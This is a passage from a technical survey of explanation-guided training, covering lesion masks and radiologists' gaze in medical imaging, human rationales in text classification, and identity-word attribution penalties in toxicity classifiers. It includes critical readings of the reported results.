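| Right for the right reasons | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best in every column, but by small margins. On photographs without patches, it raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Discarding the patched training images raised it to 0.88, even though this removed about half the benign cases.

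The collection has no photographs of a cancer with a plaster beside it, so neither test set includes this most dangerous case. Leaving out the photographs with plasters removes the shortcut but doesn't test what happens when it leads to the wrong answer, which may be why performance fell so little with ordinary training. Adding plasters to photographs of cancers would have been a more direct test.

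The low scores for the right-for-the-right-reasons loss are also weak evidence against it. Memory limits restricted Rieger and colleagues to batches of 16 images, training failed at higher learning rates, and they could not search widely for better settings. On Decoy MNIST, where memory was not a problem, the right-for-the-right-reasons loss reached 99.0% and CDEP reached 97.2%.

CDEP's more distinctive result involves a shortcut that isn't tied to any location in the image. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test set. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so they penalized the contributions of individual pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the right-for-the-right-reasons loss left it at 0.2%. The network still misread about two digits in three, but the experiment matters for medicine,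 where the difference between two scanners may affect every part of an image.

### X-rays from two hospitals

In the same year, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, proposed using lesion outlines to stop a network from relying on features peculiar to one hospital. They add the following term to the label loss:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1-M)\right\rVert_2$$

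$M$ is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ are the network's outputs for ill and healthy. The penalty uses their difference because a feature that raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the diagnosis. When the outputs are logits, the penalty doesn't depend on confidence. A logistic model with a weight of 3 on a shortcut gets a penalty of 3 whether its prediction is confident or evenly split, whereas the loss of Ross and colleagues is zero when the two classes are equally likely.

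With 128 training images, GradMask raised AUC from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans and from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours. With 64 images, it raised AUC on heart scans from 0.864 to 0.877. Given the spread over 20 runs, only the liver gain is clearly larger than chance. The brain-tumour figures appear to show a drop from 0.826 to 0.798, although the paper's text reports only gains. More importantly, the training and test images came from the same datasets, so the experiments couldn't show whether GradMask would help at a new hospital.

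In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), all four GradMask researchers worked with Joseph Viviano to test the idea when the mix of image sources changes between training and testing. They combined chest X-rays from two centres and trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the ill patients came from one centre (the PadChest collection) and 10% from the other (the NIH collection). They reversed these proportions in the test set, so a network that had learned to recognize the centre would do badly.

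In a second task, pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, again with a 90% association that reversed in the test set. The pneumonia images had boxes around the affected regions. The heart images had only a circular mask that excluded the edges of the image, because networks trained on these collections often relied on the patient's shoulders. IoU on the heart task therefore measures how well a map overlaps the middle of the image, and a high score doesn't mean that the map highlights the heart.

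Besides GradMask and the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, Viviano and colleagues tried three methods that don't supervise a saliency map:

- Foreground-only training, which here shuffled the pixels outside the mask instead of deleting them.
- ActDiff, which runs each image through the network twice, once whole and once with a shuffled background, and penalizes the distance between the two internal representations.
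- An adversarial method, which trains a second network to tell those two representations apart while the first learns to make them indistinguishable.

The table gives averages over ten runs of a ResNet-18. IoU is computed from input-gradient maps. The "no shift" columns come from separate experiments without the artificial association.

| Training | Heart, shifted: AUC | Heart, shifted: IoU | Heart, no shift: AUC | Pneumonia, shifted: AUC | Pneumonia, shifted: IoU | Pneumonia, no shift: AUC |
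|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Foreground only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The masks did help on shifted data. The unguided pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, because it still relied on the direction of the beam. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68. But without a shift, ActDiff and foreground-only training greatly reduced performance on at least one of the tasks, while GradMask did almost no harm on either.

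Better maps were a poor guide to which networks would hold up. On hearts, foreground-only training had the highest AUC and a slightly worse map than ordinary training. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best map by a wide margin, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC there and a worse map than the unguided network, whichever of three explanation methods Viviano and colleagues used to draw it. (One passage of their text reports a slight improvement in that map, which contradicts both their table and their conclusion.)

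The two did improve together in a synthetic task, where the network had to count crosses and a small box in the corner, outside the mask, gave away the answer. Differences between two hospitals may not be confined to the edges of the image, though, and penalizing the background can't remove a cue that also lies inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues add that a convolutional network can learn a filter from inside the mask and still respond to similar features outside it, so even a network that relies on the right features may have a map that highlights areas outside the mask.

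They conclude that saliency maps may be unreliable for diagnosing poor generalization, but warn that they tested small datasets under severe shifts. If anything, their results overstate how well the guided networks perform, because they chose training settings and stopping points using validation images with the same reversed association as the test images. A hospital that buys a model has no such images from the next hospital. Rao and colleagues avoided this advantage in their bird experiment.

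Guidance also requires someone to know what to mark, and attribution maps may not reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five bone-age groups after pasting a hospital's tag onto the X-rays in the pre-puberty group. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays and checked that the prediction switched to pre-puberty more than 85% of the time. Someone who already suspected the tag could see its influence in attribution maps of tagged images, but maps of untagged images gave no conclusive sign of a problem. In a related study with 200 participants and a dog-breed classifier, people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of the three kinds of explanation provided.

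### Lung nodules and several annotators

CT scans are three-dimensional, which makes them hard to annotate fully. Radiologists can't easily draw a curved surface in space, so they outline a nodule on a few slices and leave the slices between them unmarked. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) fills in the missing annotations and gives less weight to the filled-in parts that are uncertain.

Their method first trains a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image, to draw the missing outlines from the two nearest annotated slices. Each run gives slightly different outlines, and the method uses the variance at each point as a measure of uncertainty. Repeated runs are slow, so a second network learns to predict the variance directly. The method then multiplies the filled-in annotation by a weight that is low where the variance is high, and uses the result as the target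 for the classifier's Grad-CAM map.

Multiplying the target keeps uncertain points in the loss. If a point has a weight of 0.3, the loss penalizes the classifier for giving it an importance of 0.9 and also for giving it none. RES instead drops unmarked pixels from the loss.

Four radiologists annotated the lung scans, which came from 1,010 patients. Zhao and colleagues merged the four opinions with a standard 50% consensus before training, so the uncertainty in their method concerns the gaps between slices, not disagreement between radiologists. They trained on at most 100 samples and tested on data with about 26 healthy samples for every nodule. ROC-AUC is the usual AUC, while PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is much more sensitive to false alarms when positives are this rare. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

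| Training | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RES, on the middle slice only | 65.84 | 14.59 | 28.53 |
| 3D network, labels only | 97.60 | 81.72 | 14.30 |
| 3D network, plain explanation loss | 96.55 | 79.81 | 31.47 |
| 3D network, DUE | 98.58 | 87.82 | 33.28 |

Zhao and colleagues found that DUE improved ROC-AUC by 1.0 point and PR-AUC by 6.1 points over the same 3D network without guidance. The PR-AUC gain is substantial and well outside the variation between runs. They also highlight ROC-AUC gains of up to 40 points, but those are over 2D networks that were given only one slice of each scan.

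The plain explanation loss more than doubled IoU but slightly lowered both measures of prediction. DUE's IoU was only 1.8 points higher than the plain loss's, a difference within the spread of the runs, yet its PR-AUC was 8 points higher. Filling in and weighting the annotation evidently changed something that IoU doesn't measure.

The method's second test, on pancreatic tumours, is much harder to trust. The scans with tumours came from one public dataset and those without from another, so the source predicts the label perfectly in both training and testing. This association is even stronger than the one Viviano and colleagues created on purpose. The unguided 3D network reached a ROC-AUC of 96.83 with only 20 training samples, and DUE reached 99.58. Some of that performance may well come from recognizing the dataset, and the experiment cannot measure how much.

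A vote among radiologists also discards any information in their disagreement. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) address this more directly in *MAGI*, which uses a generative model to learn from several noisy and incomplete annotations of the same image. They report better predictions than earlier methods on two medical datasets.

### Where radiologists look

An eye tracker can collect guidance while radiologists do their ordinary work, without asking them to outline anything. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used recordings of five radiologists and three trainees who each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. They turned each reading into a mask that keeps a disc of the X-ray visible around every point where the eyes rested and blacks out the rest. Each disc fades towards its rim and has a radius of 87 to 200 pixels, depending on how long the gaze stayed and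 how wide the pupil was.

Kittisut and colleagues used the masks to change the training data and did not add an explanation loss. They first trained a network on the blacked-out X-rays, then replaced its final layers and trained only the new ones on the original images. At test time, the network takes whole X-rays as input and needs no eye tracker. They repeated this with seven pretrained networks and ten random seeds, and tested the networks on grading lung disease into four levels of severity, using 2,897 X-rays from other patients.

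They also tested the trained networks, without retraining, on separating normal from abnormal X-rays in two outside collections. The table gives the change in percentage points from a baseline without gaze.

| Readers whose gaze was used | F1, severity | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three trainees | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
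| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

The gain on the first outside collection is encouraging because GradMask promised improvements at new hospitals but never tested for them. On the second, no panel differed significantly from the baseline. One radiologist's gaze gave the largest single-reader gain on the severity task, 3.81 points, but came last of the eight on both outside collections, so choosing the best reader from results on the original data would have been a mistake.

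However, the baseline has a serious problem. Only its final layers were trained, whereas every gaze-guided network first had all of its layers retrained. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of gaze from that of the extra training. The obvious control would have been to retrain all layers on the 80 X-rays without masks.

The differences between panels are easier to interpret, because every gaze-guided network went through the same two stages. More readers also meant more training images, but that can't fully explain the differences, because the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three trainees and yielded a slightly smaller gain. Panels may also help because their combined masks hide less of the X-ray. In the readings done without computer assistance, one reader's mask left about 21% of the image visible, while the eight readers' masks together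 left about 45%. Kittisut and colleagues write that masking discards diagnostic signal. If so, the unmasked control might have done better still.

The benefit also depended on the type of network. With all eight readers, four of the five convolutional networks gained 10.4 to 14.8 points of F1 and the fifth gained 7.8. A Swin transformer hardly changed, and a vision transformer got worse on all seven measures. Kittisut and colleagues suspect that thousands of masked images made from only 80 originals provide too little data for transformers.

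Other recent work uses gaze for more than hiding pixels. *FixationFormer* (2026) uses experts' gaze paths directly to classify chest X-rays. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes GazeX, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on radiological findings paired with the places where radiologists looked. GazeX learns to predict those places as clusters and boxes. It also learns from short attention videos that show the order in which a radiologist inspects the image. A model could learn to reproduce a radiologist's gaze and still base its diagnosis on something else. Testing for this would require changing the regions it marks as inspected, or moving it to a hospital where the old shortcuts no longer work.

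## Documents with highlighted evidence: reviews, reading comprehension and fact checking

Text suits explanation guidance because an annotator who reads a document to label it has usually already found the deciding phrases and only needs to highlight them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this on 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them favourable. In 1,800 of the reviews, one of the three researchers highlighted the words that would encourage someone to see the film or to avoid it, between eight and nine phrases per review on average.

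### Learning from a missing phrase

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and scores a review by adding up the weights of the words it contains. From each annotated review they made several contrast copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. The classifier then had to be more confident about the original than about each copy:

$$y_i\,\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf x_i-\mathbf v_{ij})\;\ge\;\mu\,(1-\xi_{ij})$$

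Here $\mathbf x_i$ records which words occur in review $i$, and $\mathbf v_{ij}$ records which words occur in the copy without phrase $j$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, $\mathbf w$ holds the word weights, and $\mu$ is the required gap in confidence. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ allows a gap smaller than $\mu$, but the training objective penalises it.

Suppose the phrase "miserable pacing" is deleted from an unfavourable review in which neither word occurs elsewhere. The original and the edited copy then differ only in these two words. If their weights are −0.3 and 0.1, the left side is 0.2 (ignoring the scaling for review length). With $\mu=0.5$, the slack has to be 0.6, and training can reduce the slack by making the weight of "miserable" more negative.

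The constraint resembles a comprehensiveness score used as a training objective, but it uses the human rationale instead of the model's explanation. It applies to the classifier's output rather than to an attribution, so the classifier must respond to the highlighted words to satisfy it.

With 1,600 training reviews, the constraint raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or seven to eight more correct answers on a test set of 200. These figures are averages over nine overlapping training sets, and the difference was significant in a paired test. The unmarked text also mattered. An ordinary classifier did worse when Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrases from its training reviews, and worse still when they kept only those phrases. This foreground-only training did not prepare the classifier for whole reviews at test time.

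Highlighting rationales in only half the reviews gave most of the benefit. With 800 training reviews, accuracy was 86.9% without rationales, 89.2% with rationales for half the reviews and 89.3% with rationales for all of them. Training on 800 reviews with rationales for half of them also gave slightly higher accuracy than training on 1,600 reviews with labels only.

Whether that saves time depends on the annotator. For most of the people they timed, labelling and highlighting took roughly twice as long as labelling alone. At that rate, the 800 reviews would take as long as 1,200 plain labels, a quarter less time than labelling 1,600. But one annotator took about 4.5 times as long when highlighting, which would make the 800 reviews take as long as 2,200 plain labels.

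The most thorough of four annotators highlighted more than twice as many phrases as the least thorough. In a few cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase as evidence that a review was favourable, and another highlighted part of the same phrase as evidence that it was unfavourable. The learning experiments used only one person's highlights, so they don't measure how much such disagreement would harm learning.

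### Guiding gradients and attention

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so later researchers supervised attributions instead. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, added this penalty to the label loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;-Z_i\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big)$$

The network represents word $i$ as a vector of $d$ numbers $x_{ij}$, and $f$ is the network's prediction. $Z_i$ is 1 if the word is evidence for the label and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues penalize gradients on irrelevant features, but Ghaeini and colleagues apply this penalty only to relevant words because annotators can rarely declare a word completely irrelevant.

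The penalty is a weak constraint because it disappears as soon as the summed gradient on a marked word is positive, however small, and it places no limit on unmarked words. A network can satisfy it fully and still rely on a shortcut. The sum is also an odd measure of a word's influence, because it describes the effect of raising every number in the word's vector by the same small amount, rather than removing or replacing the word.

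Ghaeini and colleagues had no human rationales for their tasks, so they used simulated ones. For two datasets, the model had to decide whether a sentence mentions an event, and the marked words were those that name the event, such as "attack". For the other two, it had to decide whether a sentence from a children's book contains the word missing from a query, and that word was marked. The table shows each result without and with guidance, in percent.

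| Dataset | Accuracy | Marked words with a positive gradient | True positives lost when marked words are deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, events | 74.4 → 76.9 | 61.6 → 99.3 | 32.6 → 40.9 |
| ERE, events | 83.1 → 84.0 | 51.6 → 99.8 | 15.4 → 19.1 |
| Children's books, names | 75.5 → 76.5 | 52.3 → 98.2 | 60.4 → 61.8 |
| Children's books, common nouns | 77.3 → 77.7 | 47.8 → 99.1 | 57.4 → 60.4 |

The accuracy gains are small but statistically significant. The last two columns are more informative because they show that guidance mostly improved the explanation. It made the gradients look almost perfect, but the networks' dependence on the marked words, measured by deleting them, rose by only 1.4 to 8.3 percentage points.

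Training the attention weights to match the highlighted words also does not guarantee that a network relies only on those words. Attention applies to representations that already mix neighbouring words, so a network can place it on the rationale and still use information from outside. DeYoung and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who showed how easily training can produce deceptive attention weights.

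### Selecting the passage first

In a stricter design, the classifier reads only the passages that a selector picks. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the selector and the classifier together without human rationales. They added terms to the loss that favour short and coherent selections.

Keeping or dropping a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so ordinary gradients can't pass through it. Researchers usually sample many selections instead and estimate which ones reduce the loss, but this makes training unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) reran the method of Lei and colleagues on short film-review sentences with five random seeds, and its F1 score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

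With human rationales, the evidence selector and the label predictor can learn separately. In the pipeline that DeYoung and colleagues built for the ERASER benchmark, the first network learns to recognize the sentences that annotators marked, and the second learns to predict labels from them. At test time, the second network receives the first one's selections, including mistakes of a kind absent from its training data.

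Jain and colleagues separate the two parts without needing human rationales. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a network on whole documents and labels, then compute an importance score for each word from its attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the document.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

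The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first network, because the final answer doesn't use its predictions. On full-length film reviews, the new classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 while reading 30% of each review, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read everything. On the short review sentences, reading only 20% of the words reduced F1 from 0.90 to 0.81.

Jain and colleagues also trained the selector partly on human rationales. This helped slightly on Evidence Inference, where the task is to find what a clinical trial reported. It didn't help on MultiRC, where the model reads a passage and a question and judges whether a proposed answer is true.

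ExPred, a later method, also selects a rationale before it predicts a label. According to a survey by Gao and colleagues, it uses human rationales and multi-task learning, in which a network learns two tasks with mostly shared parameters. ExPred's two tasks are finding the rationale and predicting the label, so the selector learns what the label depends on.

All these selection methods guarantee that the final classifier receives only the extract, but they don't show how the classifier uses it, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

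The choice of extract can itself carry information about the label. For example, a selector could read a whole review, then extract a comma if the review is favourable and a full stop if it isn't. A classifier trained on these extracts could be highly accurate, but its explanation would be a punctuation mark, faithful to the classifier but useless to a reader. The risk is greatest when the selector and classifier train together and can develop such a code. FRESH trains them separately, but its selector still reads the whole document.

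A faithful extract can also miss the evidence. Jain and colleagues asked people to label 100 documents from each of two datasets using only an extract. The table shows the share they labelled correctly when the extract was an unbroken passage chosen by FRESH, an unbroken passage chosen at random, or a human rationale.

| Extract | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 84% | 65% |
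| FRESH passage | 92% | 69% |
| Human rationale | 99% | 87% |

On MultiRC, the FRESH passages were barely more useful to people than random ones. Yet the classifier scored 0.67 on these passages, close to the 0.68 of a classifier given the full text. Evidently, a classifier can reach about this score without the sentences that settle the question, which suggests that neither classifier made much use of them.

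### Which highlights help

Human rationales can still contain information that a classifier misses. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT on complete MultiRC passages. It reached 68% accuracy when tested on complete passages and 74% on passages cut down to the human rationale. In one example, the question is how many friends Susan called. The model missed the sentence saying that she has five friends, but answered correctly when given only the rationale.

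The six-point gain is a net figure. With only the rationale, the model was wrong on 26% of the examples, but it would have answered 27% of those, or about 7% of all examples, correctly from the full text. The rationales must therefore have corrected the model's answers on about 13% of all examples and made them wrong on about 7%. A model trained on every rationale equally also learns from the harmful ones.

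Carton and colleagues then damaged the rationales to find out which errors matter most. The advantage over the full text lasted until they had dropped about 40% of the rationale's words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A selector should therefore include too much rather than too little, but the usual rationale loss penalizes missed and extra words equally.

They changed the training in four ways:

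- They adjusted the loss to give missed words a different weight from extra ones.
- They made the selector choose whole sentences.
- They trained only on rationales that lead the model to the right answer.
- They marked the selected words as important for the classifier instead of hiding the rest.

Accuracy improved by 3% on MultiRC and by 0.4% on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. But the last change gives the classifier the whole text with some words marked, so it can also use the unmarked words. Its prediction is therefore no longer guaranteed to depend only on the selected words, as it was in the selection design.

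Accuracy on rationales alone can also be misleading. When Carton and colleagues included rationale-only inputs in training, accuracy on e-SNLI rationales rose to nearly 100%, probably because the dataset's annotators followed different highlighting rules for each label. For neutral pairs, for example, they were allowed to highlight words in only one of the two sentences, so the position of the highlights partly reveals the label.

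### The survey's comparison

Gao and colleagues compare these methods on film reviews, MultiRC and FEVER. In FEVER, a model decides whether a text from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. The comparison also includes a method by Glockner and colleagues that selects sentences. As with photographs, the fair comparison is between models with the same architecture. Each table cell gives accuracy, then IoU with the human rationale. MLP stands for a small feed-forward network, and LSTM and GRU networks process words in sequence.

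| Architecture and training | Film reviews | MultiRC | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+BERT, labels only | 0.756 / 0.085 | 0.627 / 0.076 | 0.872 / 0.036 |
| BERT+BERT, Carton and colleagues | 0.834 / 0.585 | 0.647 / 0.473 | 0.893 / 0.707 |
| BERT+LSTM, labels only | 0.622 / 0.043 | 0.593 / 0.106 | 0.851 / 0.157 |
| BERT+LSTM, ERASER pipeline | 0.826 / 0.598 | 0.639 / 0.448 | 0.874 / 0.679 |
| BERT+LSTM, FRESH | 0.678 / 0.569 | 0.607 / 0.437 | 0.862 / 0.627 |
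| BERT+MLP, labels only | 0.516 / 0.242 | 0.564 / 0.235 | 0.822 / 0.103 |
| BERT+MLP, Glockner and colleagues | 0.564 / 0.541 | 0.587 / 0.409 | 0.835 / 0.672 |
| BERT+GRU+MLP, ExPred | 0.794 / 0.639 | 0.638 / 0.447 | 0.903 / 0.696 |

Every guided model beats its matched baseline, except ExPred, which has no matched baseline. With the BERT+BERT architecture, Carton and colleagues' method raised accuracy by 7.8 points on film reviews, 2.0 on MultiRC and 2.1 on FEVER. IoU rose far more, going from 0.036 to 0.707 on FEVER.

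The IoU gains are weak evidence of how the classifier works. Unlike the baselines, the selector in the ERASER pipeline is trained directly on human rationales, so its IoU measures how well it learned to find the sentences that people marked.

The survey's film-review accuracies are much too low. One baseline has an accuracy of 0.516, close to chance on a balanced dataset, and an AUC of 0.478, slightly worse than chance. On reviews from the same collection, DeYoung and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.970 for a BERT+LSTM model that read the full text and was trained only on labels, while the survey's version has an accuracy of 0.622. Jain and colleagues reported 0.94 for FRESH, compared with 0.678 in the survey. Even the linear classifier of 2007 beat every film-review model in the table, reaching 88.5% without rationales. Guidance may have helped the survey's models recover from poor training,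 but that is no reason to expect it to improve a well-trained classifier.

The same problem is milder on MultiRC, where the survey's best model has an accuracy of 64.7%, below the 68% that Carton and colleagues measured for ordinary BERT. On FEVER, the survey's figures are close to those of DeYoung and colleagues, so its gain of 2.1 points is the most believable of the three. That gain is about 128 more correct answers out of 6,111, too many to attribute to chance in which examples were in the test set, although the survey doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs.

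The survey's text also contradicts its table. According to the text, FRESH has the highest accuracy on FEVER, but the table gives 0.862 for FRESH and 0.903 for ExPred. The text credits ExPred with a 1,863.9% improvement in IoU, but the table shows that rise, from 0.036 to 0.707, for Carton and colleagues.

For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what human rationales add by training Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict model with and without them. On FEVER, rationales raised the word-level F1 for agreement with annotators from 0 to 0.234, while label F1 went from 0.718 to 0.719. On film reviews, label F1 was 0.920 without rationales and 0.914 with them. They observed no strong link between agreement with people and correct predictions.

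### New topics and domains

Like most of the tests on photographs, these tests all draw training and test data from the same source, so avoiding a shortcut doesn't raise a model's score. Selection should in principle help most when the shortcut lies outside the rationale and stops working at test time, because the shortcut never reaches the classifier. But the selector has to keep finding the evidence in unfamiliar text, and on MultiRC the advantage disappeared once 40% of the rationale was missing. Selection also can't remove a shortcut inside the highlighted phrase, such as the name of a popular director.

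*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) tested FRESH classifiers, which are given only an extract of each document, both in the domain they were trained on and in others. With the two best ways of scoring words, they performed about as well in both settings as a classifier given the full text. On Yelp reviews, for instance, F1 was 97.1 with one of these methods and 96.9 with the full text. Hiding most of the text therefore did little harm, but it gave no clear advantage in new domains. FRESH chooses its extracts using a network trained on full documents, so if that network has learned a shortcut, the extract may well contain it.

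In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested human highlights more directly by using them to supervise attention in four small language models on six datasets. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Models trained on it tend to learn the vocabulary of the training topics instead of what makes a sentence an argument. In one version, the 2,000 test sentences cover topics absent from the 4,000 training sentences, so topic vocabulary helps little.

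Highlights helped BERT across domains, but the results were inconsistent between tasks and models. The earlier work that Kamp and colleagues review is also mixed, with several studies finding gains on new domains and Ferreira and colleagues (2025) finding that guidance doesn't necessarily improve classification on them.

Carton and colleagues chose rationales to train on by whether a model could already predict the label from them. Kamp and colleagues tested whether this criterion, measured by the sufficiency score, could be used to tell in advance which human rationales are worth collecting. They found that good scores did not predict an improvement from training, and that rationales with good scores were no easier for a model to find in the text.

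One reason may be that the score depends heavily on the model. BERT was generally less confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was generally more confident. The same highlights can look incomplete for one model and more than sufficient for another. The two studies also use rationales differently. Carton and colleagues give them to the classifier as input, while Kamp and colleagues use them only to adjust attention during training.

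Kamp and colleagues tested four models with only 110 to 160 million parameters, but they cite a few studies of larger models. Xie and colleagues (2024) supervised attention in models including Llama-2-7b, which has about 7 billion parameters. Their method used losses based on measures such as sufficiency and outperformed other forms of guidance. Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024) improved the answers of models such as Mistral-7B by adding attributions to the prompt, without changing the models' parameters.

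Highlights can do little to improve large models on a task like classifying film reviews, since a BERT-based classifier scored 0.970 on the full text in 2019. They are more likely to be worth collecting where a model can fit the training labels by relying on the wrong words, such as topic vocabulary in argument detection.

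## Toxic and hateful language: classifiers that react to identity words

Toxicity classifiers can fit their training labels by relying on the wrong words. Some groups receive far more abuse than others, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic comments of a training set. A classifier can lower its training loss by treating such a word as a sign of toxicity, but it then flags harmless sentences that contain it. Because hate speech is rare, researchers search for it by keyword or sample from sites where it is common, which makes the problem worse.

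In Liu and Avci's *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), a network assigned "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. After guided training, both probabilities were about 0.14.

### A target attribution for every listed word

Liu and Avci used global guidance. They wrote one list of identity words and set a target attribution of zero for each word in every comment. Their 95,692 training comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and about 10% were toxic.

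They measured attribution with integrated gradients. The method starts from an uninformative input $x'$, on which the network is uncertain, and moves in a straight line to the real comment $x$. At each of 50 steps it takes the gradient of the toxicity probability $f$, and it then adds up the results:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its vector. The attributions of all the words add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the total change in probability along the path.

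In the earlier logistic model with weights of 1 and 3, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982 along a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients divide this rise of 0.482 in proportion to the weights, giving 0.12 to the input with weight 1 and 0.36 to the input with weight 3. The plain gradient on the input with weight 3 is only 0.05 at the end of the path, because the probability has levelled off. Integrated gradients also count the steep part of the path, so they still show a model's dependence on a word when its prediction is confident.

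The explanation loss is $\lambda\sum_i(a_i-t_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target. The target is zero for a listed word. For any other word, it equals the current attribution, so the word adds nothing to the loss. If the heavier input in the example were an identity word, its penalty would be $0.36^2\lambda \approx 0.13\lambda$.

Liu and Avci compared this with replacing every identity word by a single placeholder. They tested both methods on real comments and on template sentences such as "I am …" and "I hate …", filled in with each identity word. The false-positive gap in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The figures are means of five runs.

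| Training | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, comments with identity words | False positives per 1,000 comments with identity words | AUC, templates | False-positive gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.5% | 93.1% | 11 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Placeholder | 93.9% | 91.0% | 8 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Target of zero | 95.8% | 93.4% | 8 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The benefit was small on real comments. Guidance avoided three false positives per 1,000 comments with identity words, while missed toxic comments rose from 57 to 58. Among these comments, the unguided network missed about five times as many toxic ones as it wrongly flagged harmless ones, so flagging a sentence like "I am gay" isn't typical of its errors.

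Liu and Avci rely mainly on the templates because the real test comments have the same bias as the training comments. But a classifier that ignores the identity words will get a gap of zero on the templates, since it can't distinguish sentences made from the same one. The AUC is more informative than the gap because the network still has to distinguish "hug" from "hate". The attribution target beat the placeholder on AUC and on real comments.

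The method lengthened training from one minute to 30 minutes with 50 steps along the path, or to six minutes with ten steps. Liu and Avci also used it to repair a classifier they had already trained. Two more passes through the data with the explanation loss closed the classifier's false-positive gap and left its overall accuracy at 95.5%.

A target can also be positive. Liu and Avci set a target of 1 for known toxic words when training on only 1% or 5% of the data, and accuracy improved substantially. At those data sizes, however, a rule that flags any comment containing a listed word still outperformed the network, and the advantage of guidance faded as the data grew.

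### Leaving room for context

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their target makes the classifier ignore an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) penalize the word's importance in a way that leaves more room for context. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They took 25 identity words from the most heavily weighted features of a linear classifier and used ten of them for Stormfront.

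Their explanation method, sampling and occlusion, blanks out a word and records how far the hate score $s$ drops. It repeats this with different neighbouring words, sampled from a language model, and averages the drops. The loss then penalizes the squared average for every word in the list $S$:

$$\phi(w)=\mathbb E_{\text{neighbours}}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big],\qquad L=L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

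Suppose that blanking out "Muslim" lowers the hate score by 3 with one set of neighbouring words and raises it by 1 with each of three others. The average change is zero, so there is no penalty, and the network can still treat the word as a sign of hate in the first context. Plain occlusion, a simpler version, uses only the real sentence. If that sentence has the first set of neighbours, the penalty is $9\alpha$.

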